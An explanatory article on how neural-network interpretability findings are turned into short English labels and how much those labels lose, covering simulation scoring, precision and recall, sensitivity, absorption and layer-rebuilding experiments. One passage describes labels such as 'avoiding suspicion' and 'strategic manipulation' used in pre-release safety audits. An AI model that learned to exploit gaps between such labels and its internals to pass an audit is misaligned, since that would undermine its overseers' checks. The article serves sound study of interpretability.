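# What is lost when findings about a neural network's internals are put into words

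## How findings about a model's internals become English sentences

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and its raw data are numbers. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a lay introduction from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a researcher can record the activity of every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the result on any input. People usually share the findings as sentences, such as "this neuron detects legal clauses" or "this direction stands for Arabic script". Researchers used to write these sentences by hand, but since 2023 other language models have written hundreds of thousands of them. Such a sentence, usually called a label, is a few words long, while the behaviour it describes extends over millions of inputs, so it has to leave something out.

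### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers that changes at every layer of the model. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of the feed-forward part. A neuron produces one number per token, called its activation, and counts as active when that number is positive. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all.

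Many neurons are hard to describe because they do more than one job. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

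If that is right, the thing to describe is the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for such combinations. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction drawn from a large dictionary, and each *f* is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction on this token. The directions are called features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises large totals of *f*, so that only a few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely held 4,096 features. Since a feature, like a neuron, yields one number per token, the word "unit" can serve for both.

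A circuit is a set of units and connections that together produce a behaviour. In a well-studied example, a small version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to groups of attention heads and named each group by hand. Feldhus and Kopf regard describing arbitrary circuits automatically as an unsolved problem.

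### One feature, from the model to the reader

Bricken and colleagues gave one of their features the catalogue number A/1/3450 and the name "Arabic script". They say they chose this feature because it is easy to check. Arabic letters occupy known blocks of Unicode, so a program can estimate whether a token is Arabic without human judgement.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When the researchers searched the top twenty examples for every neuron, they found only one example containing Arabic. The neuron that best tracks feature A/1/3450 responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

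The next step is isolating the unit, and the first loss occurs at this step, before anyone writes a description. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer contributes. The other 21% is missing from the features, so labeling them cannot restore it. A dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5%, so better tools for finding units can reduce this loss.

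Loss in wording is what a sentence about a unit leaves out, whether or not the unit was well isolated. Bricken and colleagues sketched an experiment to measure it. They would replace each feature's true activations with those that a language model predicts from the label alone, and see how much worse the network performs. They estimated the cost at $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, and left the experiment as a proposal.

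Then someone has to choose examples, because no explainer can read every token on which a unit is active. Arabic script makes up 81% of all the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, but 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5 and 25% of those where it is barely active. An explainer who sees only the strongest examples will therefore think the unit is more specific to Arabic script than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when strongly active but turn out to have several when weaker activations are included. They also argue that strong activations deserve the most care, since they affect the model's predictions most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), however, gives evidence that a neuron's effect on a network's output is spread quite evenly over all inputs. Both can be true if weak activations are common enough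 for their small effects to add up.

A collection of activating examples also contains no misses, so it doesn't show how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to the ones that activated it. Tian and Hu (2025) call this reliability the feature's sensitivity. They measure it by having a language model write new texts with the same properties and checking whether the feature is active on them. In a random sample, A/1/3450 missed five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature was active in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, A/1/3450 typically activates only on the second half.

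The explainer then reads the examples and writes "Arabic script". The label is true and useful, but it omits the gradation from 25% to 98%, the gap at "al-" and the preference for the ends of characters. It also omits the feature's effect, which is to make the model more likely to produce Arabic characters next. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, predictions of Arabic text got worse. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the result of the program's test for Arabic script was 0.74, which is high, but this is about as favourable a case as one could pick.

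The last step is interpretation by a reader, who often has little more than the label and takes its words in their ordinary sense. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that such explanations "often need their own explanations". For example, readers may disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

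### Labelling by hand

To describe a unit by hand, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes down what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues used a stricter version of this method. One of them, Adam Jermyn, did a blind rating of examples from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation, so that weak activations counted as well as strong ones. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the unit's activations and its effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median band of a feature scored 12, where anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable".

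The work is slow (those ratings covered 162 units) and depends on the patience of whoever does it. Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages for a very large number of units from open models, where visitors can write labels and argue about them. One comment reads "this is another mystery :(". On a different puzzle, a visitor tested a unit with a made-up sentence about characters in the game Diablo and found the unit active on both instances of "the", though very weakly on one. The proposed label was titles containing "the" or "of".

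### Explain, simulate, score

The first attempts to automate the naming were on image networks. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compared each unit with a fixed list of visual concepts and reported the best match. MILAN, from Evan Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, instead generated a free-form phrase to describe the image regions that activate a unit.

The step to language models came in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to every neuron of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and Huang and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to set it out:

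1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, pick the five excerpts with its highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give 50,000 excerpts and the top twenty.)
3. Explain: show GPT-4 these excerpts as a column of tokens, each with its activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
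4. Simulate: give GPT-4 that description with other excerpts, hide the true activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
5. Score: compute the correlation between predicted and true activations, over five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means that they don't track it at all. Most labels scored low. OpenAI's announcement, under the same title, reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of 1%; Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and a score of 0.718 would have been higher than that of about 98.5% of neurons. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell steeply as the subject models got larger. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand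 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

These low scores reflect both kinds of loss. Some neurons have no short true description, because they are polysemantic or, as OpenAI suggested, because they track concepts people have no word for. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions other than single neurons, adjusting each direction until GPT-4 could explain it well. The average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Because the search selected for explainability, the result shows that explainable directions exist but not whether the model uses them. Other low scores came from poorly written explanations. Human explainers still beat GPT-4, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

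Even the layout of the evidence can affect the explanation. Lee and colleagues replaced the column of tokens and numbers with plain text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

Both models are long out of date, and so are the numbers, but researchers still use the method. Feldhus and Kopf list ten later studies that score labels by simulation, and researchers soon extended the method from neurons to SAE features, where it works better. Labelling has also become cheaper. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

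### Who relies on labels

Most people who look at a feature start with its label, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* calls machine-written labels the primary interface to SAE features. Neuronpedia shows the label at the top of the feature's page, with the name of the model that wrote it. The quality of these labels varies. One GPT-2 feature has two: GPT-3.5 wrote "numbers or quantities", and the later GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature marks instances of the word "scores". Someone who read the page before the second label was added would have come away with a different belief about the feature. On another page, the published label is GPT-4 Turbo's statement that it found no pattern, and the page shows no score.

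Developers also consult such labels when they audit a model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes an alignment assessment that included experiments with SAE features, attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again includes an analysis of model internals, as a check on how far the behavioural tests can be trusted. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists some of the feature labels involved: "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A wrong label of this sort is more serious than a wrong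 label on a feature for Arabic script, because it could affect a judgement about whether a model is safe to release.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations of language systems in general, and the distinction applies to all these readers. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful at all. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a model. The generator will produce convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant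 will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case if the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

They conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A helpful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

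In experiments by Lee and colleagues, five of the authors rated GPT-4's labels for relatively interpretable neurons while viewing the neurons' activations, and the average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. For neurons drawn from the same pool, GPT-4's labels had an average simulation score of about 0.22, where the score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a simulator model predicts from the label. Ratings and correlations are on different scales, and the simulator, GPT-3.5, was a weaker model than GPT-4, which may have lowered the score. Still, labels that experts rated highly were a poor guide to the neurons' activations.

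Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. The label "Arabic script" is enough for someone who wants to know what text feature A/1/3450 responds to when it is strongly active, but not for someone who has to predict, token by token, when the feature will be active at all.

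## What a label claims, and where the unit disagrees

People use a label such as "days of the week" to predict a unit's behavior. They expect the unit to be active when a text mentions a day, such as Tuesday, and inactive when it mentions no day. Huang and colleagues define labeling a neuron as claiming that it is active on all the inputs the label picks out and on no others. Few short labels could meet this standard perfectly, but it lets an evaluator count how often the neuron is inactive on inputs the label picks out and how often it is active on other inputs.

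### Labels as sets of strings

A language model receives only strings of text, but the label "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to years, which are abstract. Huang and colleagues therefore take the label's meaning to be the set of strings that refer to any of those years, including "2000", "2003" and "the year before 2002". They write ⟦*E*⟧ for the set belonging to a label *E*. The set is infinite because there are infinitely many ways to refer to a year, so a test has to use a finite sample, such as the four numerals. The full list of test inputs, *Q*, also needs strings from outside the set, such as "pizza" and "$5.75", to check whether the neuron is active where the label implies it should not be.

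The claim is then that, for every input *q* in *Q*,

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧

where *a*(*q*) is the neuron's activation on *q*, or its highest activation if *q* is several tokens long. If the neuron is inactive on "2001", the label is too broad (a Type I error). If the neuron is active on "pizza", the label is too narrow (a Type II error). Two ratios summarise the errors:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) ÷ (inputs that fit the label)

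recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) ÷ (inputs that activate the neuron)

The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low when either one is low.

### A test of 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues applied this to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose labels that ought to do well, drawing 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%.

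The researchers tested each label on two sets of sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, kept the surrounding sentences, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the label. They then checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For those labels, the researchers used a pattern-matching program instead to decide what fitted.

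Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. In other words, the neuron was inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted its label, and half of the inputs that did activate it were something else. The labels are far from worthless, because the same labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. But F1 had a correlation of about -0.1 with the original simulation score, so among these 300 neurons a higher score was no sign of a better label. (All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak in so narrow a band. The figure doesn't show that the score is uninformative over its whole range.)

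One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on some days that did not follow "on", such as "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The label describes one common kind of word that comes after "on" but leaves out the grammar, which seems to matter more. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on big changes as on small ones. Of 100 labels with Type II errors that the researchers read, at least six had this problem with opposites. In most of the other cases, the unexpected inputs were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the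 rest.

Pooling neurons with similar labels helped only slightly more than pooling random ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels, and its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on 16 random neurons.

The threshold may well explain part of the 0.50 recall. The definition counts a neuron as active at any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues had presented a score above 0.8 as a sign that the label accounts for most of the neuron's *strongest* activity. A neuron that is strongly active on one thing and faintly active on many others will have low recall here even if its label is right about all the strong activity. Raising the threshold would not improve precision, because a neuron that is inactive on "Thursday" would still count as inactive.

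### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how a label can have a high simulation score and still be wrong half the time. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts used for scoring all contain "2000", and the label correctly implies activity there. The error can lower the score only if "2001" turns up among the five random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of that is

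1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

for small *p*. With one excerpt in a thousand containing "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of draws, the evidence contains no case on which the label is wrong, and the score can be a perfect 1.

The precision test uses sentences that fit the label instead of sampling from the corpus. The neuron is inactive on the half that contain "2001", so precision is 0.5. Recall is 1 because everything that activates the neuron fits the label, and F1 is about 0.67. Random excerpts seldom include the near misses that would distinguish a slightly wrong label from a right one, because most concepts are rare in ordinary text.

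### When the label itself is unclear

Measuring precision and recall requires agreement about what fits the label. For example, a neuron might be active on exactly "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and have the label "years between 2000 and 2003". If "between" includes the end points, precision and recall are both 1. If it excludes them, only two of the four activating strings fit, and recall falls to 0.5. Huang and colleagues used the inclusive reading.

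GPT-4's labels include harder cases. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not imply that the neuron is active on question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. People could clear this up in a short conversation, but the explainers of 2023 couldn't be asked follow-up questions. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their test, so much of the vagueness had already been removed from the labels that scored 0.64 and 0.50. A reader who has only the words will probably do worse.

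They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because a program either accepts a string or doesn't. However, readers would need training to understand the explanations, and the main attraction of English was that people could read it without training. It is also much harder to write a program for "personal opinions" than for "words beginning with S".

### What the strongest examples hide

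A label written from a neuron's strongest examples depends on the corpus, because those examples are only the strongest among the texts somebody searched.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the label a neuron seems to deserve can depend heavily on the texts used to study it. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the vector as a neuron. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a set of passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a 2006 announcement about a football stadium. In a set of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set on its own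 suggests an obvious label, but the three labels are unrelated.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, knowing only which dataset each group came from. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% for ten sentences drawn at random. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. But random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers, also showed a pattern in their top sentences 82% of the time. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a unit stands for something.

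Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to geometry. BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be near each other and have something in common. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset come from a different neighbourhood than those in another. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of word–neuron pairs. The trend held in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4% of pairs.

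This early experiment studied different units from those that later work labels. Each was one position in BERT's final vector for a sentence, with nothing obvious to distinguish it from a random direction, whereas a feed-forward neuron has its own nonlinear step. Later researchers followed the advice to use varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict one particular next token, and draws the top examples for each from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron whose highest activations all come from one kind of text. Varied data makes a wrong label less likely, but an evaluator still cannot learn from it what the unit does on texts missing from the corpus.

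### Gaps in a feature's coverage

Searching more text will not reveal every error, since a list of activating examples leaves out the cases where an SAE feature should activate but doesn't. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues used the term "absorption" for features that seem to represent a general property, such as "starts with S", but don't activate on some of the words that have it.

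Absorption follows from the penalty that SAE training puts on the total strength of the active features. Suppose the model's vector for the word "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, one for "starts with S" and one for "short" itself. Two separate features can rebuild the vector with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum can rebuild it equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Because the penalty is lower with one feature, training favors a "short" feature that also carries the first-letter information, and the general feature stays inactive. The label "starts with S" is then wrong for this word. The model still represents the first letter, but someone who looked only at the general feature could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

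Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, which they score as the share of new, similar texts that activate the feature. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating snippets, ten of them the strongest, and wrote ten such texts. (For a feature active on watermelons, one new text mentioned a birthday party with a watermelon-eating competition.)

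The researchers deliberately kept labels out of the procedure. When a text written from a feature's label fails to activate the feature, either the feature has a gap or the label is bad, and the result doesn't show which. In early trials, they added machine-written labels to the prompt alongside 15 examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise. The result counts against labels, though it comes from preliminary trials.

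The main results are milder. Most features in a dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that these failures were mainly due to the features rather than the texts. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts. However, the researchers had to leave out rare features and features that need a long context, which removed about four fifths of the dictionary. The remaining features may be simpler than average.

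Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven SAE designs they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were built to deal with the problems of large dictionaries. Larger dictionaries capture more of the model's activity, but each of their features covers its concept less completely.

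The word "sensitivity" can refer to either of two opposite quantities. In statistics it is another name for recall, which under the definitions of Huang and colleagues is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Tian and colleagues use it for the share of fitting inputs that activate the feature, which Huang and colleagues call precision. The meanings differ because Tian and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a concept, while Huang and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the feature. "Specificity" has a similar problem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use it for how reliably a concept is present when the feature is active, which corresponds to recall as Huang and colleagues define it.

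| What one measures | Label as predictor of the unit | Feature as detector of a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs that fit, how many activate the unit | Precision (Huang and colleagues) | Sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) |
| Of the inputs that activate the unit, how many fit | Recall (Huang and colleagues) | Specificity (Templeton and colleagues) |

### Units with more than one meaning

Low recall often means that a unit has a second or third meaning that the label leaves out. An obvious remedy is a longer label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method, PRISM, that gives each unit several descriptions. A unit in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, for example, gets three: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. PRISM then scores how well each description fits the unit's activations. It also measures how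 polysemantic the unit is by scoring how much the descriptions differ from one another.

A label with several parts covers the union of the sets its parts describe. Adding a part can raise recall and never lowers it, but it can lower precision. For example, adding "indefinite articles" brings in a huge number of uses of "a" and "an", and if the unit is active on only a few of them, the whole label's precision drops sharply. A label that covers all text has perfect recall but is useless. Scoring each description separately, as PRISM does, makes an overly broad part easier to spot.

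People who give a neuron a multi-part label assume that it has several unrelated meanings. Late in 2026 a group of researchers argued that neurons mostly don't. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed that earlier tools had made neurons' meanings look more mixed than they are. One ordinary cause is the sign of the activation. The activations of GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, so counting only positive values loses little. In many newer models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's running state, so large negative and large positive values have opposite effects, and a label covering both signs combines two different functions.

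Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The outlook has changed, but the ratio between the two figures means little because they come from different models, tools and criteria.

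What counts as one job is a matter of judgement, as the essay acknowledges. During training, a neuron that detected "iy" began to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows that history will see a single job with an offshoot. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the label "text containing 'iy'" fails on "do it yourself". The essay also describes a neuron for the Titanic that activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. So a neuron can have one job in Cammarata's sense and still have no short label that picks out all and only its inputs.

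A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), went further towards testing labels as predictions. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a newer Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers grouped each neuron's activity by how the neuron interacts with the rest of the network, and found that most neurons have either a single group or one that matters far more than the rest. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the description to predict the strength of high activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

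These results are much better than those of 2023, but comparison with random text is an easy test. The label "year 2000 and 2001" would pass it almost every time on the neuron that is active only on "2000", because random passages hardly ever contain "2001". Accuracy against near misses would measure precision better. Tigges and colleagues also report that they can describe a neuron more precisely the more strongly it is active, so the weak activations that hurt recall in the earlier test are still the hardest to put into words. They argue that weak activations matter less, since setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the part of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

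Anthropic's contribution concerns a different quantity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a finding about what neurons add, and it leaves open how many kinds of text make them active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs the neuron looks polysemantic, and judged by its output it has an obvious meaning. Its automated label, which describes when it is active, doesn't mention John. (Huang and colleagues tested causal role separately, by intervention.)

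If the 2026 findings hold up, many low recall figures would reflect mixed signs or a badly chosen description, and a separate label for each pole could raise recall without a list of unrelated meanings. Absorption would no longer concern anyone who labels neurons directly, because it arises in training an SAE, which neurons don't need. Labels were also of some practical use in Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where neurons chosen partly by their automated labels generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

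Even if a neuron has exactly one job, its label can be imprecise and cover inputs the neuron doesn't respond to. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, didn't respond to days without "on" before them. Having one job also doesn't settle what "related to" means, or correct the labels already in public databases. The 90% figure still needs an outside test. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) announced a labelling study to check it, and also measured how many neurons a model needs. To stay within the same 2.9% rise in prediction error, the largest Gemma 3 model has to keep about 286,000 neurons active on each token, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. Nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand a single token, even if every label were accurate.

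## How much of a unit's exact behaviour a sentence preserves

Precision and recall count the inputs on which a label is right or wrong. It is a stricter test to ask whether the label could replace the unit. A description is sufficient if someone who had only the description and the input could rebuild the unit. In symbols, a reader turns a label *E* and an input *x* into a predicted activation *S*(*E*, *x*), and the label is sufficient for that reader if

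*S*(*E*, *x*) ≈ *a*(*x*)

for practically every input the model meets. Here *a*(*x*) is the true activation, and "≈" means close enough that swapping one for the other makes no difference to the model's output. Sufficiency depends on the reader, because someone who recognises Arabic letters gets more out of the label "Arabic script" than someone who doesn't.

It is much easier for a sentence to describe a unit's behaviour roughly than exactly. The program that tested for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.74 with feature A/1/3450, so it accounts for about 55% of the variation in the feature's activity (0.74 squared). That is good for a two-word label, but a model has thousands of units, and their errors can add up.

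### Rebuilding one layer from its labels

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues proposed measuring this loss by running a network on activations predicted from labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, carried out a version of the experiment on Pythia 160M, a small open language model:

1. They trained a transcoder on the feed-forward part of the sixth layer. A transcoder is built like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. This one had 32,768 features, and only the 32 strongest stayed active on any token.
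2. A language model read passages that activated each feature and wrote a one-sentence label.
3. Llama 3 8B, acting as the simulator, saw a label and a passage and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted. The researchers averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
4. They rescaled the predictions by quantile normalization, explained below.
5. They kept the 32 highest predictions for each token, used them in place of the transcoder's true activations, and measured how well Pythia still predicted the next token.

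The fourth step, quantile normalization, was necessary because Llama's raw ratings were far too high. It keeps the order of a feature's predictions but replaces their values so that they have the same distribution as the feature's true activations. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only about the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. This helps the label considerably, because how often and how strongly the feature is active is taken from its measured activations, and the label is needed only to rank the tokens.

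Replacing every activation with the simulator's prediction set Pythia back to the level it had reached after 10–15% of its training. Setting the layer's output to zero did about the same damage, so a simulator that ignored the labels and called every feature inactive would have done almost as well. Some of the damage came from the transcoder, which set Pythia back to its level at about 25% of training even with the true activations. The researchers repeated the experiment with an SAE at the same layer and got similar results.

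They also tried replacing only some of the features. When they chose these at random, using the predicted activations did more damage than setting them to zero. Predicting that an inactive feature is active adds a direction to the model's state that doesn't belong there, whereas a zero adds nothing. They did less damage when they started with the features whose labels best helped a model recognise activating passages in a separate test. Replacing all the features without quantile normalization made Pythia about as bad as a model that had barely begun training.

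### Why 99% specificity is too low

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, in the ordinary statistical sense: the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly calls inactive. (Templeton and colleagues use the word differently.) On any token 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. At 99% specificity the simulator wrongly calls 1% of the inactive ones active, which makes about 327 false alarms. If it also catches all 32 active features, the share of its positive predictions that are correct is

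32 ÷ (32 + 327) ≈ 8.9%

The specificity they measured, before normalization, was only around 80%.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 1,637 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 327 | 8.9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

A simulator that identifies every active feature can raise only 32 false alarms among the 32,736 inactive features if half its predicted activations are to be correct, which is a specificity of 99.902%. If it misses some active features, a smaller share of its predicted activations will be correct at the same specificity.

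An average feature here is active on only one token in 1,024, so even an accurate label can produce mostly false activations, just as an accurate test for a rare disease can produce mostly false positives. If a label correctly identifies 99% of inactive tokens, the rebuilt layer will have about ten false activations for every real one. At 99.9%, it will have about one. An evaluator who tests labels on equal numbers of activating and random passages will hardly notice the difference between the two rates.

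Quantile normalization removes most false positives by forcing nearly all predictions to zero. This also removes many correct predictions, so the simulator misses features that are active. Keeping exactly 32 predictions causes a similar problem, because each false positive among them takes the place of an active feature.

Larger dictionaries make the task harder. With 1,048,576 features and still only 32 active, getting half the predictions right would require a specificity of 99.997%. Labels also seem to fit the features of larger SAEs less well. *FADE* (2025) suggests that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description that would still activate a feature in a small SAE may fail to activate the corresponding feature in a large one.

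### Objections to the experiment

Some of the false alarms may be due to Llama's limitations. With 8 billion parameters, it is a weak model by current standards, and a better one might have correctly judged that a token didn't fit. The labels were single sentences, and the experiment covered one layer of one very small model. It also left little room for partial success, because the transcoder with its true activations did not do much better than removing the layer's output entirely.

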